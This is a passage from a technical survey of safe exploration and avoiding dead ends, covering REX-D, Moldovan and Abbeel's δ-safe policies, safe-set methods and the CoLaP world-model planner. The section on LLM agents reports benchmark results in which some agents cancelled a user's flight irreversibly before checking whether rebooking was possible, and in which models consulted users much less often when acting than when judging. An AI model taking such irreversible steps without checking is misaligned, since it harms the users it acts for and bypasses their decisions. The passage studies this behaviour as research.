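The check looks only one action ahead. Suppose the teacher has accepted a risk of 0.35 for "flat", and the planner proposes a route with three stops and no spares at any of them. The agent checks each of the three drives to these stops separately, finds a risk of 0.35 each time, and never asks. But the chance of at least one puncture on the three drives is

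1 − 0.65³ = 0.725

so the agent accepts a 72.5% risk of being stranded on the strength of a permission for 35%. With ten such drives, the risk would be almost 99%.

Looking only one step ahead can also let the agent commit to a route too early. In step 2, the agent checks only whether the planner finds some way to the goal, however unlikely it is to work. Suppose a turn leads to a place with one spare tyre, and every road onwards passes stops without any. The turn gets a risk of 0 because the agent could repair a puncture there. The agent detects the danger only at the next junction, where the teacher may have no better action to recommend. Ng and Petrick's agent traces such failures back to the last choice it had, but only after they have happened. As future work, Ng and Petrick suggest using a learned model to look several steps ahead.

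An agent with a planner could also calculate the risk of the whole route. For the route with three stops, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.65³, or 27.5%, and the agent could show the teacher this figure instead of the risk of the next drive. The calculation requires more planning but uses the same rules as the one-step check. The agent's question would also be more useful, because a teacher who is told only that each drive has a 35% risk can't easily tell how likely the whole trip is to succeed.

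### Results in simulation

Martínez and colleagues compared REX-D with and without the avoidance procedure in 2,500 runs of the smallest Triangle Tireworld problem, where every move carried a 35% risk of a puncture. After 15 episodes, REX-D succeeded in 98% of attempts with avoidance and 88% without it. This means about 50 failures instead of 300 across the runs, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With avoidance, REX-D needed about one more demonstration per run on average.

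They also simulated the assembly task. All the pegs stood upright for the first ten episodes, but from the eleventh, one lay flat on the table. Ordinary REX-D showed the behaviour described earlier and kept placing this peg directly instead of learning to stand it up first. With avoidance, the robot recognised the direct attempt as dangerous and asked the teacher about it. Across 500 runs, its success rate rose above 90% within 11 episodes of the change, with an average of 0.9 more demonstrations.

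The assembly result better illustrates why the robot asks questions. When it asked about a dangerous plan, the teacher showed it an action it would not have looked for, and after that it could manage by itself.

Neither experiment shows how much of the gain comes from asking at the right moment. The version with avoidance received more teaching, and Martínez and colleagues didn't include a learner that got one extra demonstration at an arbitrary time. They also report how many demonstrations the agents requested but give no separate count of confirmations, so the teacher may have had to answer more questions than reported.

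The thesis experiments with a simulated teacher were also run under favourable conditions, because the teacher is a program that plans with the correct model and always finds the best action. Martínez Martínez argues that the program performs much like a human teacher because it follows an optimal policy, but only people who know the task that well would do the same.

### Clearing a table

Martínez and colleagues also ran the assembly program on a real robot, but did no systematic experiments with it. The only measured results from a physical robot come from a different task, in which a robot arm clears two plates, two cups and a spoon from a table. The robot should stack the objects first so that it makes fewer trips to the kitchen. A plate may fall if placed on a cup or spoon, and a cup may fall if placed on a spoon. The tableware was plastic, and the experimenters counted an object as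 broken if it fell from a considerable height.

The reward function subtracts 0.05 for each ordinary action and 1 for taking a stack to the kitchen. It also subtracts 5 for each broken object, and adds 5 when the table is clear. Combining two stacks therefore avoids a penalty of about 1. If a breakage has no consequences beyond its penalty, the robot should combine them only when the risk of breaking an object is below about 20%.

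Martínez Martínez trained one model with avoidance and one without, each for eight episodes with a teacher available, and then ran each model 15 times.

| | With avoidance | Without avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared the table in one stack, nothing broken | 67% | 60% |
| Cleared it in one or two stacks, nothing broken | 87% | 60% |
| Broke at least one object | 13% | 40% |
| Average reward in successful runs | 3.54 | 3.58 |

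In three of its 15 runs, the safer model left two stacks separate because joining them was too risky. It earned roughly 2.7 in each of these runs, compared with 3.78 when it made a single stack. Its average reward in successful runs was therefore slightly lower, but it succeeded more often. This is the behaviour the method should produce, since the robot gives up a little reward to avoid a serious accident.

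However, the percentages represent breakages in 2 of 15 runs and 6 of 15 runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.21. If both models had the same true breakage rate, a difference at least this large would occur in about one experiment in five. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take more than 40 runs per model.

The 15 runs in each group also all used the same learned model, so they measure how well that model performed. Another eight episodes of training could have produced a better or worse one. To compare the learning methods, the experimenters would have to repeat the training as well, not just add more runs. The result from the real robot is consistent with the simulations, but the evidence that avoidance works comes from the simulations.

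### How far the safety claim holds

Martínez and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2015 paper that the method "guarantees the safety of planned actions", but their robot broke something in two of 15 runs with the method switched on. Martínez Martínez attributes the remaining breakages to imperfect actions and perception. That is plausible, but it means the guarantee depends on conditions a working robot doesn't meet.

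The method can't prevent the first failure of each kind, because the library starts empty and the agent adds a literal only after a dead end. A robot that can lose pegs, break cups and jam its gripper will probably have to do each of these once. Breaking a plastic cup is acceptable, but damage that ends the robot's working life is not. A designer who knows the dangers could enter them in advance, though this gives up the aim of starting with no knowledge of the task.

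The rules also have to be correct. REX-D learns them with a greedy search, which is fast but may not find the best set. If the search omits an outcome, the agent can't simulate it. Each rule also has an extra outcome for rare effects, which can include dangerous ones. This outcome has a probability but no literals, so the check has nothing to apply to the current state. If a cup shatters once in fifty attempts and the learner counts this as a rare effect, the shattering adds nothing to the expected risk. The search for excuses also ignores effects with low probability, so the agent may fail to identify the cause even after the accident.

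The method also requires full observability, which the table-clearing task doesn't fully meet. A plate can hide the spoon underneath it from the camera, so the robot has to keep track of objects it can't see. If it loses track of the spoon, it assumes the plate is flat when checking whether it can safely place a cup there, although the plate is tilted. Its prediction may then be wrong even if it is correct for the state the robot believes it is in. In 2014, Martínez and colleagues left partial observability to future work, noting that the search for causes would then have to include facts the robot may not have observed.

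Both the planner and the teacher can make mistakes. If the planner stops too early, the robot asks an unnecessary question. If the planner's model is wrong, it may find a plan that can't work, and the robot then detects no danger. A teacher can slow the robot down by being too cautious, or do lasting harm by wrongly confirming an action. Martínez and colleagues expect the robot to recover from poor demonstrations, but it has no way to correct a wrong confirmation, because it will no longer ask about risks up to the new limit.

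If all these conditions hold, the agent won't take a planned action whose calculated one-step risk for any known dangerous literal is above the level a teacher has accepted. The simulations suggest that this prevents most repeated failures, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that planned actions are safe.

### Later agents that ask for help

Since the work by Martínez and colleagues about ten years ago, later researchers have kept the idea of asking a teacher but changed what triggers the question. Their methods differ mainly in whether the agent asks before or after it gets into trouble.

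An agent can ask for help after it gets stuck instead of asking permission before it acts. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method for agents with neural networks, such as a simulated robot arm that may push an object off a table. PAINT trains a classifier to recognise states from which the agent can't get back to where it started. When the classifier detects such a state, the agent calls a person, who resets the environment and labels some of the states it has visited since the last reset.

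The person doesn't have to label every state, because the halving search described earlier can find the last recoverable one with about 14 labels for 10,000 steps. The agent then values every action that leads to a state labelled irreversible below any action that keeps it in reversible states. In difficult object-handling tasks, the agent needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

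PAINT needs no symbolic rules or planner, so it can be used where REX-D can't. But it relies on someone being able to undo the damage. For example, an agent can repeatedly knock an object off a table while it learns, because a person can put the object back. If nobody can undo the damage, the agent needs to ask for help before it acts, as it does with REX-D.

Uncertainty is another possible trigger. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that also uses symbolic states and has a fixed budget of questions. After each round of training, it tries out its policy and finds the state in which it is least sure what to do. It measures this by the entropy of its choice,

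H(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The expert replies with one or more preferred actions and, optionally, the conditions under which the advice applies. In a submarine game, for instance, the expert can tell the agent to move up whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen.

This kind of advice generalizes well, and the agent can overrule it. The agent follows the advice only with a certain probability, which can fall over time, so bad advice does less lasting damage than a wrong confirmation in REX-D. However, the trigger is less suited to dead ends because it depends on how sure the agent is, not on what an action may lead to. A driver who takes the short road 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06, compared with 0.69 for one who takes either road with probability 0.5. The first driver is therefore much less likely to ask, but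 much more likely to end up stranded. REX-D would question that driver's plan because it checks what the action may lead to.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, an agent can learn in a world with irreversible errors while needing its mentor less and less often.

AI agents built on large language models now face the same decision when they book travel, delete files and send messages for their users. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

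Some agents took an irreversible action before noticing a problem. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and told the user the rebooking had failed. An agent that considered each possible result of cancelling, as REX-D does, would have had a reason to stop. But it would have needed to check which seats were available to recognise the dead end, and nothing forced these agents to check before cancelling.

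In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), ten models first judged whether an agent should carry out a proposed action or check with the user, then did the same tasks themselves with simulated tools. Every model chose to check with the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. When judging, the models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to approve an action without checking if it could not be undone, although some of the paired reversible and irreversible scenarios also differed in other ways.

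Pochampally also gave three of the models cases where a written policy determined the right decision, and they followed it with a balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%. REX-D leaves even less to the agent's judgement, because the check is built into the program and runs before every marked action in a plan.

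## Exploring only where a way back is likely

REX-D can add a danger to its library only after that danger has caused a dead end, and a detector trained on records needs those records to include other agents' failures. A helicopter may not survive its first failure. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice pilot learns to fly a model helicopter without crashing it. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, lands it, and goes a little higher each time. While trying out the controls, the pilot stays low enough that the helicopter would still land safely if they shut it down. The pilot can do this without ever having crashed, because they only check whether they can still land the helicopter.

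### Outbound and return policies

Moldovan and Abbeel turn this caution into a condition on policies. The agent starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. It leaves a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy π_o. At a random moment T, the recall time, someone calls it back, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

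E_P [ E_{S_T} [ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T by following π_r in world P) ] ] ≥ δ

Here P is one possible world and S_T is the agent's state at the recall time. The inner average is over the states the agent may be in at the recall time, and the outer average is over the possible worlds, weighted by the belief. The user chooses the safety level δ. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require δ to be 1, because most physical systems have a tiny chance of being broken by an unlucky sequence of events.

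For convenience, they assume the recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, it comes after about 100 steps on average. A danger 500 steps ahead then hardly counts, because the recall is more than 99% likely to come first. But the agent replans after every step, so the danger counts for more as it gets closer.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

The definition looks more complicated than it needs to be, and Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to each of three simpler ones.

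Risk depends on which states and actions the agent uses and how often it uses them, so listing the safe ones and forbidding the rest is not enough. Suppose every drive along a mountain road carries a 5% chance of sliding off it for good. An agent that goes out and back once gets home with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. If it makes the trip twice, the probability falls to 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. At a safety level of 0.90, only the first plan is acceptable, though both use the same road. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit.

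The definition requires a single return policy to be used in every possible world, because it isn't enough for a way home to exist in each one. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the way back from a certain place is through an upper passage in one and a lower passage in the other. If the wrong passage is a trap, an agent that reaches that place knows a way home exists but has only a 50% chance of taking it.

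The third idea is to average the possible worlds into one transition model and check whether the agent can get back in that model. In one of the grid worlds, an agent that moves east can get back only over a square whose height it hasn't seen. The height is equally likely to be any of five values, one of which is too high to cross, so the true chance of getting back is 0.8. Trying again doesn't help if the square is too high, because its height doesn't change.

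In the averaged model, each attempt to climb the square succeeds with probability 0.8, whatever happened before:

| Attempts | Chance of return, true belief | Chance of return, averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9999999 |

The averaged model treats one unknown fact as if it were redrawn at random on every attempt, so an agent that relies on it will consider almost any drop safe if it can keep trying to climb out. A learner that estimates transition probabilities by counting and then plans as if they were exact can make the same mistake.

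### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes at least one of the three alternatives in every clause true. On the map, each clause becomes a row of three places, one for each alternative. The way home crosses every row, and the agent can pass through a place only if its alternative is true. The agent considers every combination of values equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for safe policies would also solve the puzzle quickly.

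The difficulty comes from not knowing the transitions. In an earlier workshop version of the work, Moldovan and Abbeel note that the problem becomes tractable when the transition probabilities are known. Their approximation therefore uses the averaged model after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It has two steps:

1. *Find the best way home.* In the averaged model, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching home and a penalty σ for each uncertain action on the way. An ordinary planner finds the best return policy. The value v(s) of each state is then a lower bound on the true chance of getting home from there.
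2. *Explore within the limit.* The agent looks for the outbound policy with the highest exploration bonus, such as the imaginary rewards of R-MAX, among those that satisfy

E [ Σ_t γ^t ( (1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ δ

The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the recall comes at a given step, and v(S_t) is the value of being in state S_t when it does. The second term penalizes uncertain actions on the outbound journey. A linear program can solve this step. The agent then takes one action, updates its belief with what it has observed, and repeats both steps. If the solution chooses randomly among several actions, the agent takes the safest of them, because random choices sometimes made it wander without exploring much.

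The penalty comes from comparing the averaged model with the true belief. Let P(s′) be the chance that an action leads to s′ in one possible world, p(s′) the average of this chance over all worlds, and V(s′) the chance of getting home from s′ in that world. To make the averaged model exactly right, one would have to add

Σ_s′ E [ (P(s′) − p(s′)) V(s′) ]

at every step. Calculating V for every possible world is too much work, but V always lies between 0 and 1. When P is larger than p, the product is at least 0. When P is smaller, the product is at least P − p. Adding up these worst cases gives

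σ = Σ_s′ E [ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ]

This is never positive, and it is zero for an action whose effects the agent already knows. If a move works in a fraction q of the possible worlds and never works in the others, σ = −2q(1 − q), which is minus twice the variance.

For the unseen square, q is 0.8 and the penalty is −0.32. The value of standing on the far side is then

v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32, so v = 0.6

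The true figure is 0.8, so the method estimates the risk of being stranded at 40% instead of 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid worlds, where the agent moves east only at safety levels of 0.6 or lower. The overestimate comes from using a bound that is quick to compute. If the chance of getting back is 50%, v is 0 and the agent treats return as impossible.

The theorem in Moldovan and Abbeel's conference paper has "max" where it needs "min", which matters to anyone who implements the method from that paper. With "max", the penalty for the unseen square would become a bonus of 0.32 and v would be 1.4, which can't be a lower bound on a probability. The algorithm in the same paper and the theorem in the longer version both have "min".

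The agent can later take a move it once refused. In another grid world, a diagonal move looks unsafe at first because the agent knows of no way back. After seeing more of the map from elsewhere, the agent finds that the move is safe and takes it.

The safety level applies to each plan, not to the whole exploration, because the algorithm takes the agent's current state as the new home each time it plans. If an agent with δ = 0.98 took the full 2% risk of losing its way back on 35 independent occasions, the chance of still having a way back to where it began would be 0.98³⁵, or 49%. REX-D has a similar problem with a permission that it checks one drive at a time.

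### Exploring a simulated Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a height map of Mars made from satellite images. They divided an area of 2 by 1 kilometres into a grid of 50 by 100 squares. A simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees without slipping, so it could easily get into a crater it couldn't leave. It began with a blurred version of the map and measured the heights around it as it drove, measuring nearby heights more accurately. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the heights, measured as entropy, and how long it took to plan each step.

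| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the one without a constraint. The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, where it had little left to see for its remaining steps. The constraint made the other rovers skip some informative moves, but they could keep driving. A rover that applied a level of 0.98 to the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one.

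The level of 0.70 gave by far the best result, but that doesn't make it the best choice for a real rover. The results come from one stretch of terrain, with a single figure for each level, and a rover that accepts more risk will sometimes lose its route back early. The penalty also makes the method stricter than the chosen level suggests, so the rover at 0.70 probably took risks smaller than 30%. A level of 1 was impossible, presumably because the belief about heights always left some chance of a steep slope.

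Results from random grid worlds are stronger evidence that caution can help exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel ran 1,000 experiments on 10-by-10 grids and fewer on larger grids, up to 40 by 40. Adding the safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered.

Each step takes 5.9 seconds to compute, so 15,000 steps take about a day. That would be slow for a drone but not for this rover. The simulation is based on the Mars Science Laboratory, which needs about 16 minutes to cover the 20 metres from one square to the next.

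### Growing a set of safe states

The safety of this method depends heavily on the prior belief. If the prior gives a steep ramp no probability, the agent will rely on a way back that may not exist. Later researchers have tried using simpler prior knowledge. Their agents start in a small set of states that someone has declared safe, and they expand the set by assuming that similar states or actions behave similarly.

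*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that every state has a safety value, which the agent can measure only by visiting the state, and with some noise. A state is safe if this value is above a threshold. The agent knows where each action leads and knows a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how quickly the safety value can change from one state to the next.

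Suppose the threshold is 0, the agent's measurements show that its present square has a value of at least 0.5, and the value changes by at most 0.2 per square. A square two steps away then has a value of at least 0.1 and must be safe. One three steps away could have a value of −0.1, so the agent has to measure closer to it first. The algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set only if it passes three tests:

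- its safety value is above the threshold, according to this calculation;
- the agent can reach it in one step from the current set;
- the agent can get back to the current set by a path of safe states.

The last test keeps the agent from entering an area that is safe but has no exit. The agent next visits the state whose value it is least sure of, choosing only from safe states that might help enlarge the set.

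SafeMDP requires known transitions, which is a strong assumption for an agent that is still learning how its actions work. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) drop this requirement and apply the smoothness assumption to the transitions. They count a state as safe if the agent can get from it to the starting set, so they need no safety value.

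Suppose an action has taken a robot from position 10 to position 12, and the action's results differ by at most 1.5 times the distance between starting points. From position 10.4, the same action must then lead to somewhere between 11.4 and 12.6. If that whole range lies in the safe set, position 10.4 is safe too, even though the robot has never tried the action there. Each further observation gives another range, and the true result must lie where all the ranges overlap. Bıyık and colleagues can therefore guarantee that the robot is able to return, whereas the other methods show only that it probably can. Setting the limit of 1.5 too high only slows exploration, but setting it too low invalidates the guarantee.

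Both methods assume that an action always has the same result in the same state, so neither can handle a random puncture. Smoothness also describes many dead ends poorly. In Triangle Tireworld, a stop with a spare may be next to one without, and the road doesn't get gradually worse between them. Similarly, a peg either stays in the gripper or rolls off the table.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick et al., 2020) uses analogies instead, and allows actions to have random outcomes. The designer supplies a measure of how similar the effects of two actions are, even if they take place far apart. The agent considers actions at the edge of its safe set that could help it reach its goal, and tries to establish a way back from each. If it is too unsure what an action on that path does, it practises a similar action inside the safe set. Once it is sure enough, it considers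 the states that may come next, and continues until the path leads back to the safe set. A driver could learn the risk of punctures on the short road this way, by driving on similar roads with spares at both ends. REX-D also transfers experience between roads, but nothing stops it from gathering that experience on the short road.

Other methods allow random outcomes, but the agent must be given their probabilities. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider a rover that may skid on sand or ice. The rover is given the probability of each skid but has to learn which places are dangerous. On a finite grid, it enters a state only if it can return to the safe set with probability 1. To check this, the program keeps only the states where some action might move the rover back towards the safe set and cannot take it outside the states still under consideration. It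 repeats this until no more states are removed.

Suppose a rover in a hollow climbs out with probability 0.6 at each attempt and otherwise stays where it is. This is allowed, because the rover will eventually get out. If each attempt also carries a 1% chance of sliding into a crater, the rover's chance of getting out is 0.6/0.61, or 98.4%. A safety level of 0.98 would allow this, but the rule of Shinde and colleagues forbids it.

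This strictness also explains why a set of safe states is enough here, despite Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample. On the mountain road, each drive added a 5% risk. If no permitted action can leave the set, repeating those actions adds no risk. However, the rover estimates which places are dangerous from noisy measurements, so its return is certain only if those estimates are right. In the version for continuous spaces, which a robot arm needs, Shinde and colleagues drop the guarantee of a return. The robot then avoids danger at each moment but may get stuck.

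SafeMDP also becomes slow as measurements accumulate, because it estimates safety values with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian processes with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however many measurements there are. However, its agent is more conservative and needs more measurements to enlarge its safe set.

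Murali and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 40 by 40 squares of terrain from the Martian site that Moldovan and Abbeel had used. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing and never entered an unsafe state. An earlier method with Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe state once. Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe, nearly three times as many as the earlier method. This count can't be right as printed, because the grid has only 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe.

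Researchers in control engineering have extended the approach to machines with continuous motion. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the controller maintains a set of all dynamics consistent with its data and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It collects data where its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. As the set of possible dynamics shrinks, the safe region can grow.

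The following table compares what each method needs with what it promises. All the promises depend on the prior knowledge being correct.

| Method | What someone must know beforehand | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A prior belief over possible worlds | Each plan leaves a chance of return of at least δ |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Where each action leads, a safe starting set, how smooth the safety values are | With high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck |
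| Bıyık and colleagues | That actions have fixed results, a safe starting set with known paths, how smooth the transitions are | The agent can certainly return to the starting set |
| *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* | A safe starting set, how similar different actions are | With high probability, the agent stays safe and acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps |
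| *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | A safe starting set, a range of possible dynamics | The system stays safe and explores as much as it safely can, to within a tolerance, in bounded time |
| Shinde and colleagues | The probability of each result, a safe starting set, how smooth the safety values are | On a finite map, the agent can return with probability 1 if its safety estimates hold |
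| Murali and colleagues | Where each action leads, a safe starting set, how smooth the safety values are | With a chosen probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and it ends with a nearly optimal policy |

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) doesn't assume that the dynamics are smooth. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's errors on recorded data into limits on its future errors, and then calculates which states the system could reach within those limits. This gives a probabilistic safety guarantee for a controller over a fixed number of steps. But the limits require recorded data from the system, so they can't make collecting that data safe.

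### When home and the goal give different answers

An agent that can always return home may still be in a dead end, because a dead end depends on the goal. The delivery truck from the section on diagnosis shows how much a test for returning home can differ from a test for dead ends. The truck's home is the depot, and its three units of fuel are just enough to fetch the parcel from the farm and take it to the shop.

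| Drive | Fuel left | Can it return to the depot? | Can it still deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the depot to the shop, without the parcel | 2 | Yes | No |
| From the depot to the shop, with the parcel | 0 | No | Yes, it has arrived |

If the only test of a drive is whether the truck can get back to the depot afterward, the truck may make the drive that ruins the delivery but not the one that completes it. Defining the home state more precisely doesn't solve this. If that state includes a full tank, no drive passes the test, because every drive uses fuel.

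In their workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent can achieve its objective and then return to the start, which they expect to be true in most interesting problems. When it is true, an agent that passes the return test is also likely to be able to reach the goal. If an agent can get back to its exact starting state with probability 0.9, and can reach the goal from there with probability 0.8, its chance of reaching the goal is at least 0.72. The assumption is false for the truck, which can't make the delivery and still get home.

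The return test is nevertheless useful early in learning. An agent that has just left home has some experience of the way back, while the way to the goal may lead through places it has never seen. Once the agent's model contains a complete plan, the agent can instead test whether the goal is still reachable, which would let the truck make its last drive. But if the truck hasn't yet learned that driving uses fuel, either test would let it go to the shop first.

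## Planning with learned neural world models

The return tests in the previous section mostly work on maps whose places a program can list. An agent that sees through a camera has no such list, but it can train a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. Predicting every pixel is wasteful, so many recent world models compress each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict the next embedding. LeWorldModel (2026), for example, compresses a 224-by-224-pixel image into 192 numbers.

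To plan with the world model, a program encodes a picture of the goal, generates a few hundred random action sequences and predicts the embedding at the end of each. It keeps the sequences that end nearest to the goal's embedding, generates similar ones, and repeats. The agent executes the beginning of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

### Why this planner crosses the ice

Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, use a simple example to explain why such a planner overlooks dead ends. An agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing a patch of ice, or in 20 by walking around it. (One step here covers five elementary actions.) Halfway across, the agent falls through the ice with probability 0.5 and stays there until the episode ends at step 50. The expected time for crossing is

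0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

so the agent should walk around. The planner crosses, for two reasons.

The first reason is that the world model is trained to minimize the squared error of its predictions, so it learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a safe crossing had the embedding 0, a fall had the embedding 1, and the two were equally likely, the model would predict 0.5, which matches neither. The second reason is that distance to the goal doesn't depend on whether the agent can still get there. An agent that has fallen through the ice near the goal gets a better score than one that is still walking but farther away.

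More computing power doesn't solve the first problem. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds, in both of which walking around takes 20 steps. In one, crossing always leads through the in-between state to the goal in 10 steps. In the other, half of all crossings end in a fall. The average outcome of crossing is the same in both, so a planner that predicts only the average has to act the same way in both. If it crosses, it loses 10 steps on average in the world with falls, and if it walks around, it loses 10 in the other.

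### Three changes to the planner

Chowdhury and colleagues keep LeWorldModel unchanged and build a new planner around it, called contingent latent planning, or CoLaP.

A small second network adds random variation to each prediction, so the planner gets several possible futures for each plan instead of one average. In training, this network scores better when its samples are close to what really happened and when they differ from one another. The expected score is best when the samples follow the true distribution of outcomes. The network is trained on 5,000 episodes that the world model has never processed, because the world model partly memorizes its own training episodes, which would make outcomes look too predictable. The planner draws eight futures per plan. For one recorded moment on the ice, two of the eight futures (25%) contained a fall, compared with a real rate of 29% on the ice.

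The planner uses a learned estimate d(z, z′) of the fewest steps needed to get from z to z′, in place of the distance between embeddings. Training pushes this estimate up for random pairs of recorded images, to a limit of about 50 steps, but holds it at or below 1 for images one step apart. No recorded episode leads back out of the ice, so the one-step limit doesn't keep the estimate for getting out low. The planner averages the estimated time to the goal over the eight futures. A fall in one of them adds about a whole episode's worth of steps to that future's estimate, so the planner needs no separate penalty for dead ends.

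The estimate has to differ between the two directions. Suppose the agent is at z and falls to z′ in one step, so d(z, z′) ≤ 1. The time from z′ to the goal g can't be longer than going back to z first and continuing from there. If d were symmetric, it would follow that

d(z′, g) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, g) = d(z, z′) + d(z, g) ≤ 1 + d(z, g)

and the fall would put the agent at most one step further from the goal. A plan's total score also counts the steps after the fall, but Chowdhury and colleagues show that a fall can add no more than three times the planning horizon to it. With their usual horizon of five steps, that is 15. Crossing would then have an average score of at most 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5, and the planner would still prefer it to the 20 steps around.

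**Branching plans.** In a second example, two doors lead to the goal, each in 10 steps, and one of them is locked at random. Trying the locked door first adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds only 2, for a total of 12. A planner that considers only fixed action sequences never checks the switch, because a fixed sequence can't depend on what the switch shows. CoLaP pairs each plan with an alternative. It sorts the eight futures into two groups by what the agent would observe after one or two steps, and continues each group with whichever plan suits it better. The agent executes only the first two steps before planning again, so the alternative is used only to estimate the value of looking first. The alternative doesn't help on the ice, because the ice breaks without warning.

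The time estimate can make a recoverable state look like a dead end if the recordings contain no way out, just as a transition model can if it lacks an action. It also counts the fewest steps, so lucky crossings make the ice look like a shortcut. The planner accounts for the risk only when the ice lies within its horizon.

### Results on nine tasks

The test tasks were simulated, and each success rate comes from 200 episodes. In the seven tasks with an irreversible event, a typical crossing of the dangerous area fails half the time.

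| Task | Original planner | CoLaP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past an ice patch | 75.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Choose between a cracked floor and a safe door | 39.0% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| Walk despite random pushes (nothing irreversible) | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the unlocked door (nothing irreversible) | 0% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Move an arm past a narrow danger zone | 60.5% | 92.0% | 79.0% |
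| Move an arm past a wide danger zone | 57.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| Push a block that can fall into a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% | 42.0% |
| Push a block when the pusher can fall | 46.0% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| Carry a cube over a hole | 0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

CoLaP averaged 66.8%, compared with 60.0% for the next best method, CoLaP without branching, and 45.4% for the original planner. The true average for CoLaP without branching is probably higher than 60.0%. The paper says this version used eight futures, but its results on four of the tasks are identical to those the appendix gives for 32 futures. With the eight-future results reported elsewhere in the paper for these four tasks, its average would be about 63.9%, and CoLaP's lead would be less than three points.

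Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the components separately on four tasks that a planner with a single prediction solves almost perfectly when the danger is removed. With none of the three components, the success rate was 55.4%. Sampled futures alone raised it to 61.9% and the time estimate alone to 67.9%, but together they raised it to 88.9%. The combination helps more because sampled futures can include a fall, which the time estimate can then score as leaving the agent far from the goal. Adding branching raised the success rate to 91.4%. With a symmetric time estimate and no branching, the rate was 61.1%. Giving a planner with a single prediction 20 times as many action sequences to try added 10 points on the ice task and almost nothing on the others.

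Performance was poor on the three object-handling tasks because planning fails there even without the danger. With the pit switched off, a planner with a single prediction pushed the block to its goal in 19.5% of attempts. The safe route first leads the pusher away from its position in the goal image, and a planner that looks five steps ahead rarely completes it. In the cube task, the embedding barely changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and matches the arm's pose to the goal image. Policies learned directly from the recordings did better on all three tasks.

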